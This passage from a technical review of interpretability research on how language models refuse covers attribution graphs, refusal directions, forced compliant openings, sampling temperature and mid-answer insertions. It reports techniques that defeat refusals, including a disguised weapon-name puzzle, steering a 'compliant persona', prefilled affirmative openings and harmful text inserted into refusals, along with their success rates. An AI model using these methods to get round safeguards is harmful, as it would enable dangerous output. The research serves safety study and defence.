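Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In the graph for this refusal, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate features for harmful requests in general, then features for refusing, and finally the word "I".

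Suppressing the features for the danger led Haiku to write the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning. Without the harmful-request features, it no longer refused at once, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than to an advertisement. Without the features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, it opened with a warning instead of its standard apology.

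The second result comes close to testing what happens when the judgement changes but the topic stays the same, which patching could not do. Haiku still had the information that the mixture is dangerous, but it didn't refuse. In this case, refusal depended on classifying the request as harmful, not just on registering a danger. However, the suppression went further than removing the features, because it set them to a negative multiple of their usual strength, a value they never take in normal use.

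Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that harmful-request features often fire on the blank line between the user's request and the word "Assistant". They mention this as a tendency and give no counts. If it holds, the model would represent the particular danger within the instruction and form the general classification at least partly on the template tokens that follow.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same structure in connections that hold across prompts. Features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail, feed the general harmful-request features. The specific features are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories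 of harm, and that later training connects them to a general one. This agrees with the evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model uses to judge a request. But the dictionaries are weak evidence for this explanation, because a dictionary can only learn features that are active in its training text, and pretraining text contains few refusals.

### A request that Haiku recognised too late

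In another case, a user hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked Haiku to solve it and immediately explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote out the name, gave one sentence of partial instructions, and broke off with "However, I cannot".

According to the graph, Haiku solved the puzzle without first recognising the weapon. Separate features each promoted a piece of the answer, and the pieces came together only in the output. No feature for the weapon was active beforehand, so there was nothing to activate the harmful-request features. On the template tokens, two features related to harm or refusal reached only about 2 per cent of the strength they reached for the undisguised request, though a less specific one reached 30 per cent.

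Writing the name didn't trigger a refusal either. Features for the weapon became active, but those for *making* it did not until Haiku restated the request in its own words. The features for making it then reached about 80 per cent of their usual strength, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5 per cent because Haiku had already started a sentence of instructions. A little later, Haiku backed out in about 30 per cent of continuations. After the first specific detail, nearly all continuations finished the sentence or clause.

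To test this account, the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon when Haiku first wrote the weapon's name. Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to no more than 6 per cent at any strength they tried. Evidently, Haiku had not refused at first because it had not connected the weapon with the request for instructions.

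In this example, Haiku decided to refuse while writing its response, not at the instruction or the template. The refusal features could respond to the harm only once Haiku had written it out, and grammar then delayed the refusal further. This is only one prompt, though, and changing a single word of the puzzle made Haiku very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

### What the graphs miss

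Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. A larger problem for studying refusal is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head selected it. In the puzzle case, the researchers suppressed the features that mark a new sentence. With attention held fixed, Haiku mostly refused directly, without the "However", but when attention could change in response, Haiku kept complying. Part of the mechanism that let Haiku refuse at the end of the sentence was therefore in attention, and the graph did not capture it.

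A failed version of the same disguise was even harder to explain. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey report that Haiku refused this version immediately. The graph contained no features for making the weapon, and most of the paths leading back from the harmful-request features ended in error nodes. This suggested that "make" played no part in the refusal, so replacing it with "detect" should not change the answer. Haiku refused the resulting harmless question too, saying that it did not provide advice about "creating" weapons. The test confirmed that "make" had not caused the original refusal, but the graph did not show what had.

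Feature labels can also mislead. In the public example texts, one feature looked specific to making bombs, but it fired more strongly on a username that contained the word "bomb".

Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic later studied attention directly, in a task where Haiku withholds an answer without openly refusing (*Circuits Updates*, November 2025). Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When a statement of harmful intent came first, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. A feature for correct answers still favoured the right option in about 93 per cent of cases, so the information was mostly still available in the model. But the attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer no longer reliably attended to it.

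Goel and colleagues traced most of this to one feature, which is active when Haiku refuses a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Suppressing the harm-detection feature it interacts with did not consistently restore accuracy. This may be because many layers contribute to assessing harm, while the response to that assessment depends on fewer components. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 48 per cent, so that result fits a disrupted search for the answer better than a deliberate choice of the wrong one. Ordinary refusals may work differently.

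### Harm in the middle layers, refusal in the last

Kompella and Mahajan traced refusal through the layers of Sarvam-30B, the multilingual reasoning model from their steering experiments. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, each of which contains 128 small networks (experts) and uses six of them for each token. They used 100 pairs of harmful and matched benign requests as prompts, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

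The middle layers represent harm similarly across languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.95 with each other and about 0.90 with the English direction. The same layers carry little information about the prompt's language. A classifier identified the language 99.6 per cent of the time from layer 1, 40 per cent from layer 11 and 96 per cent from layer 18, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing.

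Sarvam nevertheless complies more often in the Indian languages, and Kompella and Mahajan conclude that this isn't because it fails to detect harm. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong. In English, the difference between harmful and benign states was about one and a half times as large as in the other languages, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points more accurate.

Harm readings also predict refusal only moderately. The average readings for refused and answered prompts differed most in layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the readings are normally distributed. The change that accompanies a refusal lies in a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan measured this change where the model outputs its verdict, by subtracting the average state for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. The resulting vector's cosine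 with the harm direction did not exceed 0.10 in any layer, and its length grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 13.7 in layer 11 and 81.7 in layer 18.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the one Zhao and colleagues found, the two directions come from different tokens. The longer difference in layer 18 need not mean that refusal forms there, since hidden states generally grow with depth.

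### A push that fades and a push that lasts

Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers added the harm direction once, in layer 10, the log-probability of a refusal token rose by 1.62 in layer 12 and by only 0.62 in layer 14, and it fell by 1.31 at the output. Adding the direction in several layers at once made the effect last only one or two layers longer. These values are a rough guide at best, because they come from converting middle-layer states into token probabilities as if they were final states.

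Pushing along the harm direction at every generated token restored refusal in 65 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 50 to 78), compared with about 13 per cent for a random direction of the same length. The harm direction's effect depended on the layer.

| Layer of the repeated push | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

Layer 10 gave 65 per cent in the main test and 80 per cent here, at the same strength, so small differences between layers mean little. The fall after layer 10 is much larger. Kompella and Mahajan take it as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. On this reading, the model has already used the harm signal by the later layers, so changing it there has less effect. But they used the same multiplier at every layer, and if the push did not grow along with the hidden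 states, it was relatively weaker in the deeper layers.

They also infer that Sarvam assembles a refusal over the course of its answer. The repeated push is consistent with this, but its effect could instead come through the text the model writes. A model that receives a harm signal at every token may write more cautious reasoning, which later tokens then attend to. Comparing pushes during the reasoning with pushes during the final answer would help distinguish these explanations.

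### Components for and against refusal

To find what produces the refusal token, Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each block adds to its logit. One method multiplies a block's output by the sensitivity of the logit to that output. It gave +9.5 for the experts in layer 18, the last layer, and −8.9 for the attention in the same layer, with every other layer near zero. A second method, which splits the logit into direct contributions from each block, gave the same signs for layer 18 but also −3.0 for the experts in layer 17. The experts in the last layer therefore seem to promote refusal, and the attention there seems to oppose it.

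They then changed these components and measured how many refusals returned and how much the model's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a ratio of 1 between perplexity after and before the change means no damage.

| Change in layer 18 | Refusals restored | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
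| Output of the experts doubled | 50%, in a test with n = 6 | 2.16 |
| Output of the always-active expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| A few selected attention heads edited | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

Weakening the attention output was the only change that restored many refusals while causing few on benign prompts (one in 35). Weakening it further helped less, which suggests that this attention does more than oppose refusal. Edits to single heads failed, but that result is hard to interpret because most of the outputs hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, and Sarvam refused 3 per cent without any edit.

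The experts that respond to harm also differ by language near the output. In layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language. In layer 18, it shared only zero to two, about as many as expected by chance. This could explain how a common harm signal leads to uneven refusals across languages, but nobody has tested it by intervening on the experts.

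Part of the pattern recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28 per cent of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. Experts in layer 47 promoted refusal with a score of +10.2, attention in layer 40 opposed it with a score of −10.2, and the harm-related experts again diverged between languages nearer the output. Strengthening the experts raised the refusal rate by 24 points, to 59 per cent, but strengthening them further did not raise it any more. Weakening the opposing attention did not change perplexity, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how it affected the refusal rate.

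They ran Qwen without a written chain of thought and did not repeat the generation experiments on it. The findings that a single push fades, a repeated push works, and refusal builds up over the answer so far come only from Sarvam.

### Refusal and persona

Intervening in a late layer can also prevent a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a "compliant persona" and added it to a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tried to undo the effect on 313 harmful requests, either by removing the persona direction or by adding a refusal direction.

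| Condition | Llama refused (%) | Qwen refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8 | 69.6 |
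| Persona added, refusal direction added six layers earlier | 2.6 | 23.0 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal, and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. Their best-known figure, the recovery to 96.8 per cent, is the least informative, because removing a direction in the layer where it was just added cancels the addition. Removing it two layers earlier had no benefit because it had not yet been added. The useful result came from removing it two layers later. The persona could already have affected other components by then, yet most of the refusals came back.

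The contrast between early and late refusal directions is less reliable. When the early direction was added, one safety classifier marked 98 per cent of Llama's answers as unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them. Adding the direction may have damaged the output instead of strengthening a refusal that the persona then blocked. The persona alone often damaged the output too. With no direction added, 56 per cent of Llama's answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic.

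It is also doubtful that the direction represents a persona. Zhong and Li computed it by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive, and several of the evasive instructions told the model outright to refuse. They argue that the direction doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between the two was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But even with a cosine of −0.18, adding a vector of length 20 lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 3.6, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Zhong and Li showed that refusal can be blocked late in the computation, but they never removed the persona direction from an unmodified run, so they haven't shown that ordinary refusals depend on a persona.

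### Separate features for harm and refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues looked for the chain from harm to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the features that mattered most for refusing each of seven kinds of harm. They called the features common to all seven "refusal features" and the rest "harm features".

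Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing random sets with a hundred times as many features reduced it by 5 and 19 per cent. So harm features drive refusal features, as in Haiku, but about half of the activity had other sources or came from harm features the search missed. The labels "harm" and "refusal" also depend partly on how the features were defined. A feature common to seven kinds of harm might represent harm in general, and the search considered only features close to the refusal direction.

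When disguised requests succeeded, the refusal features were 73 per cent weaker in Gemma and 40 per cent weaker in Llama than with plainly worded versions of the same requests. The harm features were 49 per cent weaker in Gemma but only 10 per cent weaker in Llama. Llama seems to have detected the harm without refusing, while in Gemma the disguise also weakened detection.

Features upstream of refusal can be very specific. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, studied three harmless prompts that Gemma-2-2B answers but comes close to refusing. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, a feature for infectious disease was enough to trigger a refusal. A feature upstream of refusal can therefore represent a topic rather than a judgement of harm.

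### Several directions, one effect

Refusals with different causes might use different directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model they tested, and any mixture of these directions in positive proportions changes refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions. All eleven kinds responded similarly to steering.

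The models respond similarly to steering with different directions partly because of a ceiling effect. At the strengths Joad and colleagues tabulate, most directions made the models refuse over 90 per cent of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences. Removing directions revealed more differences. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The researchers attribute both results to a core set of features shared by all kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to a few kinds.

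Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar division in Gemma-2-9B between refusals of harmful requests and refusals to reveal the system prompt. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing features aligned with the harm direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent but left refusals to reveal the system prompt at 100 per cent. Suppressing features aligned with the system-prompt direction cut refusals to reveal the prompt to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent.

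When Khindkar and Povarova added a harm direction to questions about the system prompt, Gemma still refused at least 80 per cent of the time, but its stated reasons changed. The frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore come from a signal that did not help cause the refusal. The percentages are rough because they are based on 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, and the claim that the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits rests on small differences between three layers.

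### Why one direction does not mean one component

A single direction can switch refusal on or off in many models, but changing a single component usually has little effect. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced the output of individual attention heads at the final token of a refused prompt with the output from an answered one. The strongest heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests and none of the 10 refusals of harmful requests, although the latter is a small sample.

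These findings are compatible, because many components can write to the same direction. Suppose four components each add 1 to the refusal reading, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 2.5. Removing any one of them leaves 3, so the model still refuses. Removing the direction takes away all four contributions, so the model no longer refuses. The same model can therefore appear to have a single refusal mechanism when the direction is removed, and none when components are removed one at a time. Chowdhury and colleagues found an intermediate case in Llama, where swapping three heads had a large effect under one roleplay scenario and a partial effect in reverse.

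*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted groups of parameters in two model families to see which ones store the ability to refuse. Most of the effect came from MLPs, particularly in layers 8 to 11. This is compatible with the late components in Sarvam, even apart from the difference in models, because parameters in the middle of a network could turn a harm signal into a tendency to refuse, and the last layers could turn that tendency into words.

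Simple addition may also understate the redundancy. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Joad et al., 2026) reports refusal features that stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. In the example with four components, a fifth would switch on as soon as one of the others was suppressed, and the reading would return to 4. A graph of the undisturbed model would not include the fifth.

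## Experiments on the opening tokens of the answer

A model may lean strongly towards refusing by the end of the prompt, but the state at the last template token directly sets only the probabilities of the first answer token, and later tokens also depend on the answer so far. The chance of a refusal is therefore a sum over the possible first tokens $t$:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid t)$$

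Suppose the answer to the phishing request begins with "I" 95 per cent of the time and with "Subject" 5 per cent of the time. The model refuses in 98 per cent of the answers that begin with "I", but in only 5 per cent of those that begin with "Subject", so it refuses about 93 per cent of the time overall. When the answer begins with "Subject", the model will probably comply, even though every hidden state in the prompt is the same in all runs. Forcing the answer to open with a word like "Subject" makes every run one of these probably compliant ones.

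### Where safety training changes the predictions

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training mostly makes a refusing first token more likely, and does less to make the model refuse after a compliant one.

They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models. For each of 330 harmful requests, they obtained a harmful answer from another model whose safeguards no longer worked. They then went through each answer token by token, gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared what the two predicted next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

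$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For example, if the chat model gives refusing tokens a total of 95 per cent at some position and the base model gives them 10 per cent, a calculation with just those two groups of tokens yields about 2.0. If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, it yields 0.02.

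The divergence between the chat and base models' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. This means that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues note that divergence measures how far the predictions differ, not which model's are safer. The divergence may also fall partly because later words are easier for any model to predict, which leaves less room for a difference. Running the same comparison on harmless answers would show how much of the fall is related to refusal.

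Their behavioural evidence is more direct. Forcing the chat version of Llama to start with the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful outputs from almost nothing to 42 per cent after five tokens and 52 per cent after ten. The share then levelled off, reaching 57 per cent after forty tokens, when a judge model still classed more than four in ten outputs as not harmful. Some of these may have been poor answers, but the plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training affects only the opening.

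The reverse experiment used the base models. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, compared with 16.4 per cent when the answer had to begin with "I cannot" and 2.1 per cent when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the three figures were 85.4, 8.7 and 1.0 per cent. Pretrained models can already finish a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by teaching the model to begin one.

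Qi and colleagues also tested the role of the opening tokens by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions for them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent. When they added a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the predictions for the first five answer tokens, and weakly discouraged changes for later tokens, the same examples raised the rate to 4.6 per cent.

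### Why the changes stay near the start

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes answers the model generates itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason that would apply even though training covers every token of a refusal. When a model learns from an example, the loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is

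$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

so a token the model already expects produces little change. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 0.95, because the refusal has become predictable, the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that when later tokens are almost certain, and training steps are small enough, training leaves the model's predictions for them close to where they began.

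In two base versions of Llama, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but it settled at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. At 0.5, training's push on a token is still half its maximum, so the proof better explains why training favours early tokens than why later ones would hardly change.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early answer tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that produce them receive training signal from many positions. Its argument that early tokens also have shorter chains of dependence seems less convincing, because the direct route from a token's hidden state to its own prediction passes through the same number of layers at every position.

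### A forced opening and an unchanged prompt

These findings show that the opening matters, but not how it overrides the harm signal in the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, investigates this using a short affirmative opening in six small and medium-sized chat models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Refused after a forced opening (%) |
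|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 24 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100 | 15 |

Most of the answers actually complied. In a sample of 50 from the smallest Qwen model, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful material.

Kwon acknowledges that a forced opening can't change the prompt's hidden states, but only an experiment could show that those states contained a strong harm signal. In the smallest Qwen model, a probe at the last prompt token gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that the model answered after the forced opening, 0.966 to the harmful requests that it refused without one, and 0.055 to harmless requests. The similarity of the first two scores adds little evidence, because the two groups consist almost entirely of the same requests.

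Outcomes varied more with a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In this comparison, the harm reading helped to predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the layer. The harm signal thus still influences the answer when the opening is weak, but a strong opening outweighs it.

### Restoring the harm signal during the answer

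If the opening outweighs the harm signal, strengthening the signal while the model writes might bring refusal back. Kwon added the harm direction in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the four forced tokens and the next 18 tokens that the model generated.

| Tokens that received the harm direction | Strength | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3 |
| whole window | normal | 41 |
| whole window | half | 0 |
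| first half | normal | 42 |
| first half | double | 47 |
| second half | double | 6 |

Steering the first half of the window worked as well as steering all of it, while steering the second half did almost nothing even at double strength. Halving the strength over the whole window removed the effect, so the steering has to exceed some threshold at each token, and weaker steering over more tokens can't make up for it. Kwon concludes that the forced opening takes effect in an early stretch of the answer. Steering only the start of the answer restored refusal in just 9 per cent of cases, so this stretch is longer than a single token.

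However, the two halves differ in more than timing, because all four forced tokens are in the first. In a follow-up test, steering the whole first half restored refusal in 57 per cent of cases, but steering only its generated tokens never did. Steering the forced tokens and the first generated token restored refusal in only 10 per cent. The harm direction evidently has to be applied to both the forced text and several of the tokens after it. Kwon did not test steering the forced tokens together with only *late* generated tokens, which would show whether it matters that the generated tokens come early. The window is also short, so its second half is still near the beginning of a normal answer.

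In a run with 100 requests, the harm direction restored refusal in 48 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 14 per cent for 24 random directions of the same length. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 22 to 46 percentage points. With separate requests for fitting and testing, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. But individual random directions restored refusal in anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of cases. This limits what the recovery can prove, because a random direction can do as well as the harm direction.

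Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests brought refusal back to 100 per cent, but so did the other control, which used the average state for *harmless* requests. Any such replacement seems to break the continuation that the forced text had set up, after which the model falls back on refusing. Without this control, the result would have looked like the paper's best evidence that the harm signal controls refusal.

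### Transplanting the state of a model that is refusing

Kwon next computed a vector by taking the model's average hidden state over the first generated tokens when it refused normally and subtracting the average over the same positions when it complied after a forced opening. Adding this vector to the early generated tokens restored refusal in 74 per cent of 100 new requests. Adding it throughout the answer restored refusal in 78 per cent, adding it to only the first generated token did so in 13 per cent, and adding a random vector of the same length did so in none. In Phi-3-mini, adding the vector to the early tokens restored refusal in 69 per cent of requests, compared with 2 per cent for a random vector.

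The vector was also fairly selective. With the same forced opening on harmless requests, it raised refusals only from 12 to 18 per cent. It also worked when applied only to the generated tokens, where the harm direction had failed.

This is good evidence that changing early answer states can reverse the outcome, but the vector probably contains more than a decision. The model was writing an apology in one set of runs and instructions in the other, so the difference between the averages also reflects the wording. Adding the vector may mainly make the states resemble those in the middle of an apology, which the model is then most likely to continue. Computing the vector from refusals and compliant answers that begin with identical words could separate the decision from the wording.

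### What keeps the answer on course

A forced opening could keep influencing the answer because later tokens continue to attend to it, or because the first generated tokens carry its effect forward. Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the first nine generated tokens to the forced ones. A control run removed the same amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt. The block can't affect the first generated token, whose probabilities come from the state at the last forced token.

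| Qwen2.5-1.5B with a forced opening | Refused (%) | Harmful content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 3 | 51 |
| Early attention to the forced tokens blocked | 24 | 18 |
| Late attention to the forced tokens blocked | 4 | 53 |
| Early attention to other tokens blocked | 1 | 50 |

Early attention to the opening therefore accounts for part of the opening's effect, though most answers were still not refusals. Phi-3-mini gave nearly the same result, with refusals rising from 1 to 25 per cent.

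The refusals that came back had two possible explanations. Safety training might have created a mechanism that the forced opening suppresses, and the block might have released it. Or the model might continue the opening as it would any other text, and the chat model might fall back on refusal when that continuation is interrupted. The base version of the same model can help to tell these apart, because it has had no safety training and so has no such mechanism to suppress. In that base model, the block cut harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, and the control left it at 64. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68 to 30 per cent with the block and to 66 with the control.

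So most of a forced opening's effect comes from ordinary text continuation, and the opening doesn't need to disable anything specific to safety. Kwon found the same for the MLPs. A patch that removed the opening's influence only through the MLPs at early generated tokens made the compliant continuation less likely in both the base and the chat model, but hardly raised the chance of refusal words in either.

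A small difference between the two models remained. When the attention block lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, refusal words gained about 24 per cent of the lost probability in the chat model and 3 per cent in the base model. Safety training has added some tendency to refuse, but this measurement can't show whether the opening had been suppressing that tendency or whether the tendency only appears when the compliant continuation becomes less likely.

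The results were more mixed in the larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. Blocking attention reduced harmful content from 16 per cent to zero but did not restore refusals, which went from 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The answers that lost their harmful content apparently did not become refusals, which supports the view that refusal is only one of several possible fallbacks.

### The search for a single decision direction

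Kwon used the 70 requests with the weaker opening to look for a direction that separates refusing from complying when every request is harmful and has the same opening. The best difference-of-means direction across all layers and the first four generated positions reached an AUROC of 0.73. Adding this direction to the answer restored few or no refusals. A logistic-regression probe on the same kind of states reached about 0.85, and Kwon concludes that the decision is readable but spread over many directions.

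The comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion. A logistic-regression probe is linear, so its score also comes from projecting onto one direction, given by its weights. The gap between 0.73 and 0.85 shows that a difference of means is a poor way to choose that direction, but it doesn't show that the decision needs several. The failed steering experiment is better evidence against a simple switch, though it tested only the difference of means. The sample is also small, and in SmolLM2 the difference of means scored slightly higher than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

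A single researcher, Kwon, ran the full set of interventions, and only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Kwon also published the controls that undermined earlier claims, which makes the remaining results more credible. Still, models this small may have weaker safety training than large commercial ones, and the forced opening lost some of its effect in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Refusal at high temperature

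A model can also depart from its usual refusal by chance, without any forced text. Sampling software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the phishing example, the log-odds of "I" over "Subject" are 2.9. Doubling the temperature halves them, which raises the chance of "Subject" from 5 to 19 per cent. If the change in temperature affected only the first token, the refusal rate would fall from 93 to 81 per cent, while the hidden states in the prompt would stay the same.

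In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models with up to 27 billion parameters. They recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each of those requests at high temperature. On average, 91.9 per cent of the samples were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, however, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the requests received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

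If every request had the same 8 per cent chance of losing its refusal in each sample, more than half would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed shares are well below that, so the losses must be concentrated in certain requests, presumably those where the model's tendency to refuse was weaker to begin with.

A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the greedy answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 in all seven models. Under sampling, however, the same state can lead to either refusal or compliance, so for some requests a probe can detect the tendency to refuse at the end of the prompt, well before the outcome is settled.

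When a model departs from its usual refusal opening, it usually still refuses. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B normally refuses with a stock phrase, 43 per cent of high-temperature samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. Yet in the larger set of harmful requests, only 6.2 per cent of samples at that temperature were coherent non-refusals, up from 4.3 per cent at the ordinary temperature. It was mainly the wording that changed, as refusals with a stock opening fell from 72.5 to 47.3 per cent and refusals with other wordings replaced them. Checking for a list of stock phrases would have misclassified many of these as compliance. The result also limits the claim that the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, since many different openings lead to refusal.

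Howard and colleagues found that models rarely started to comply and then refused, doing so in 31 of 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding. In those cases, the model declined after a median of 22 tokens, usually after offering to help but before giving any of the requested content.

Howard and colleagues also looked for the layer where refusal words appear in Qwen2.5-7B by reading token probabilities from the intermediate layers. In all 17 refusals examined, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28. They state that this does not identify a causal decision point. The two measurements are also taken at different tokens. The probe that predicts refusal is applied to the last prompt token, whereas the prediction of "sorry" is read at the answer's second token, when the model has already written "I'm". The late appearance of "sorry" therefore does not show how early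 in the layers the model tended towards refusal at the end of the prompt.

Sparse-autoencoder features associated with refusal were active less often at high temperature, but this may also reflect differences in wording. One late-layer feature was active on 56 per cent of the first four answer tokens when a sample repeated the greedy opening, and on 26 per cent when it opened with a different known form of refusal.

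### Refusals that break down later

If safety training mainly affects the opening, a refusal should hold once the opening is past. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then produced harmful answers in more than three-quarters of cases, even after a long stretch of refusal. In a version of the Llama model trained further on ordinary refusals, the passage worked about as well in the middle of the answer as at the start.

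The first tokens therefore matter in ordinary use only because the model tends to continue whatever it has begun, and normally nothing interrupts it. This agrees with Kwon's finding that a forced opening works largely through text continuation. It also fits the steering results in Sarvam-30B, where a harm signal had to be applied throughout the answer to restore refusal.

However, a model can comply after harmful text is inserted into its refusal even if the refusal was already settled under normal sampling. After several sentences of apology, nearly all of the model's own continuations may be refusals, because it would almost never write the harmful passage itself.

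Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, likewise report that short insertions at any point in generation can substantially change how safely a model continues. They also find that the alignment of a model's hidden states with refusal directions does not predict its resistance to such insertions. The sum at the start of this section would suggest this result. A hidden state aligned with refusal directions makes a refusing next token likely, but resistance to inserted text depends on what the model does after an *unlikely* token. Training for deeper refusal changes that response directly, while *Any-Depth Alignment* tries to use the refusal tendency found at the assistant header to trigger refusal later in the answer.

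## Reasoning models: resampling and probing the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before it answers. The chain becomes part of the model's own context, so it can affect the answer in much the same way as a forced opening. If $c$ is a complete chain, the chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid c)$$

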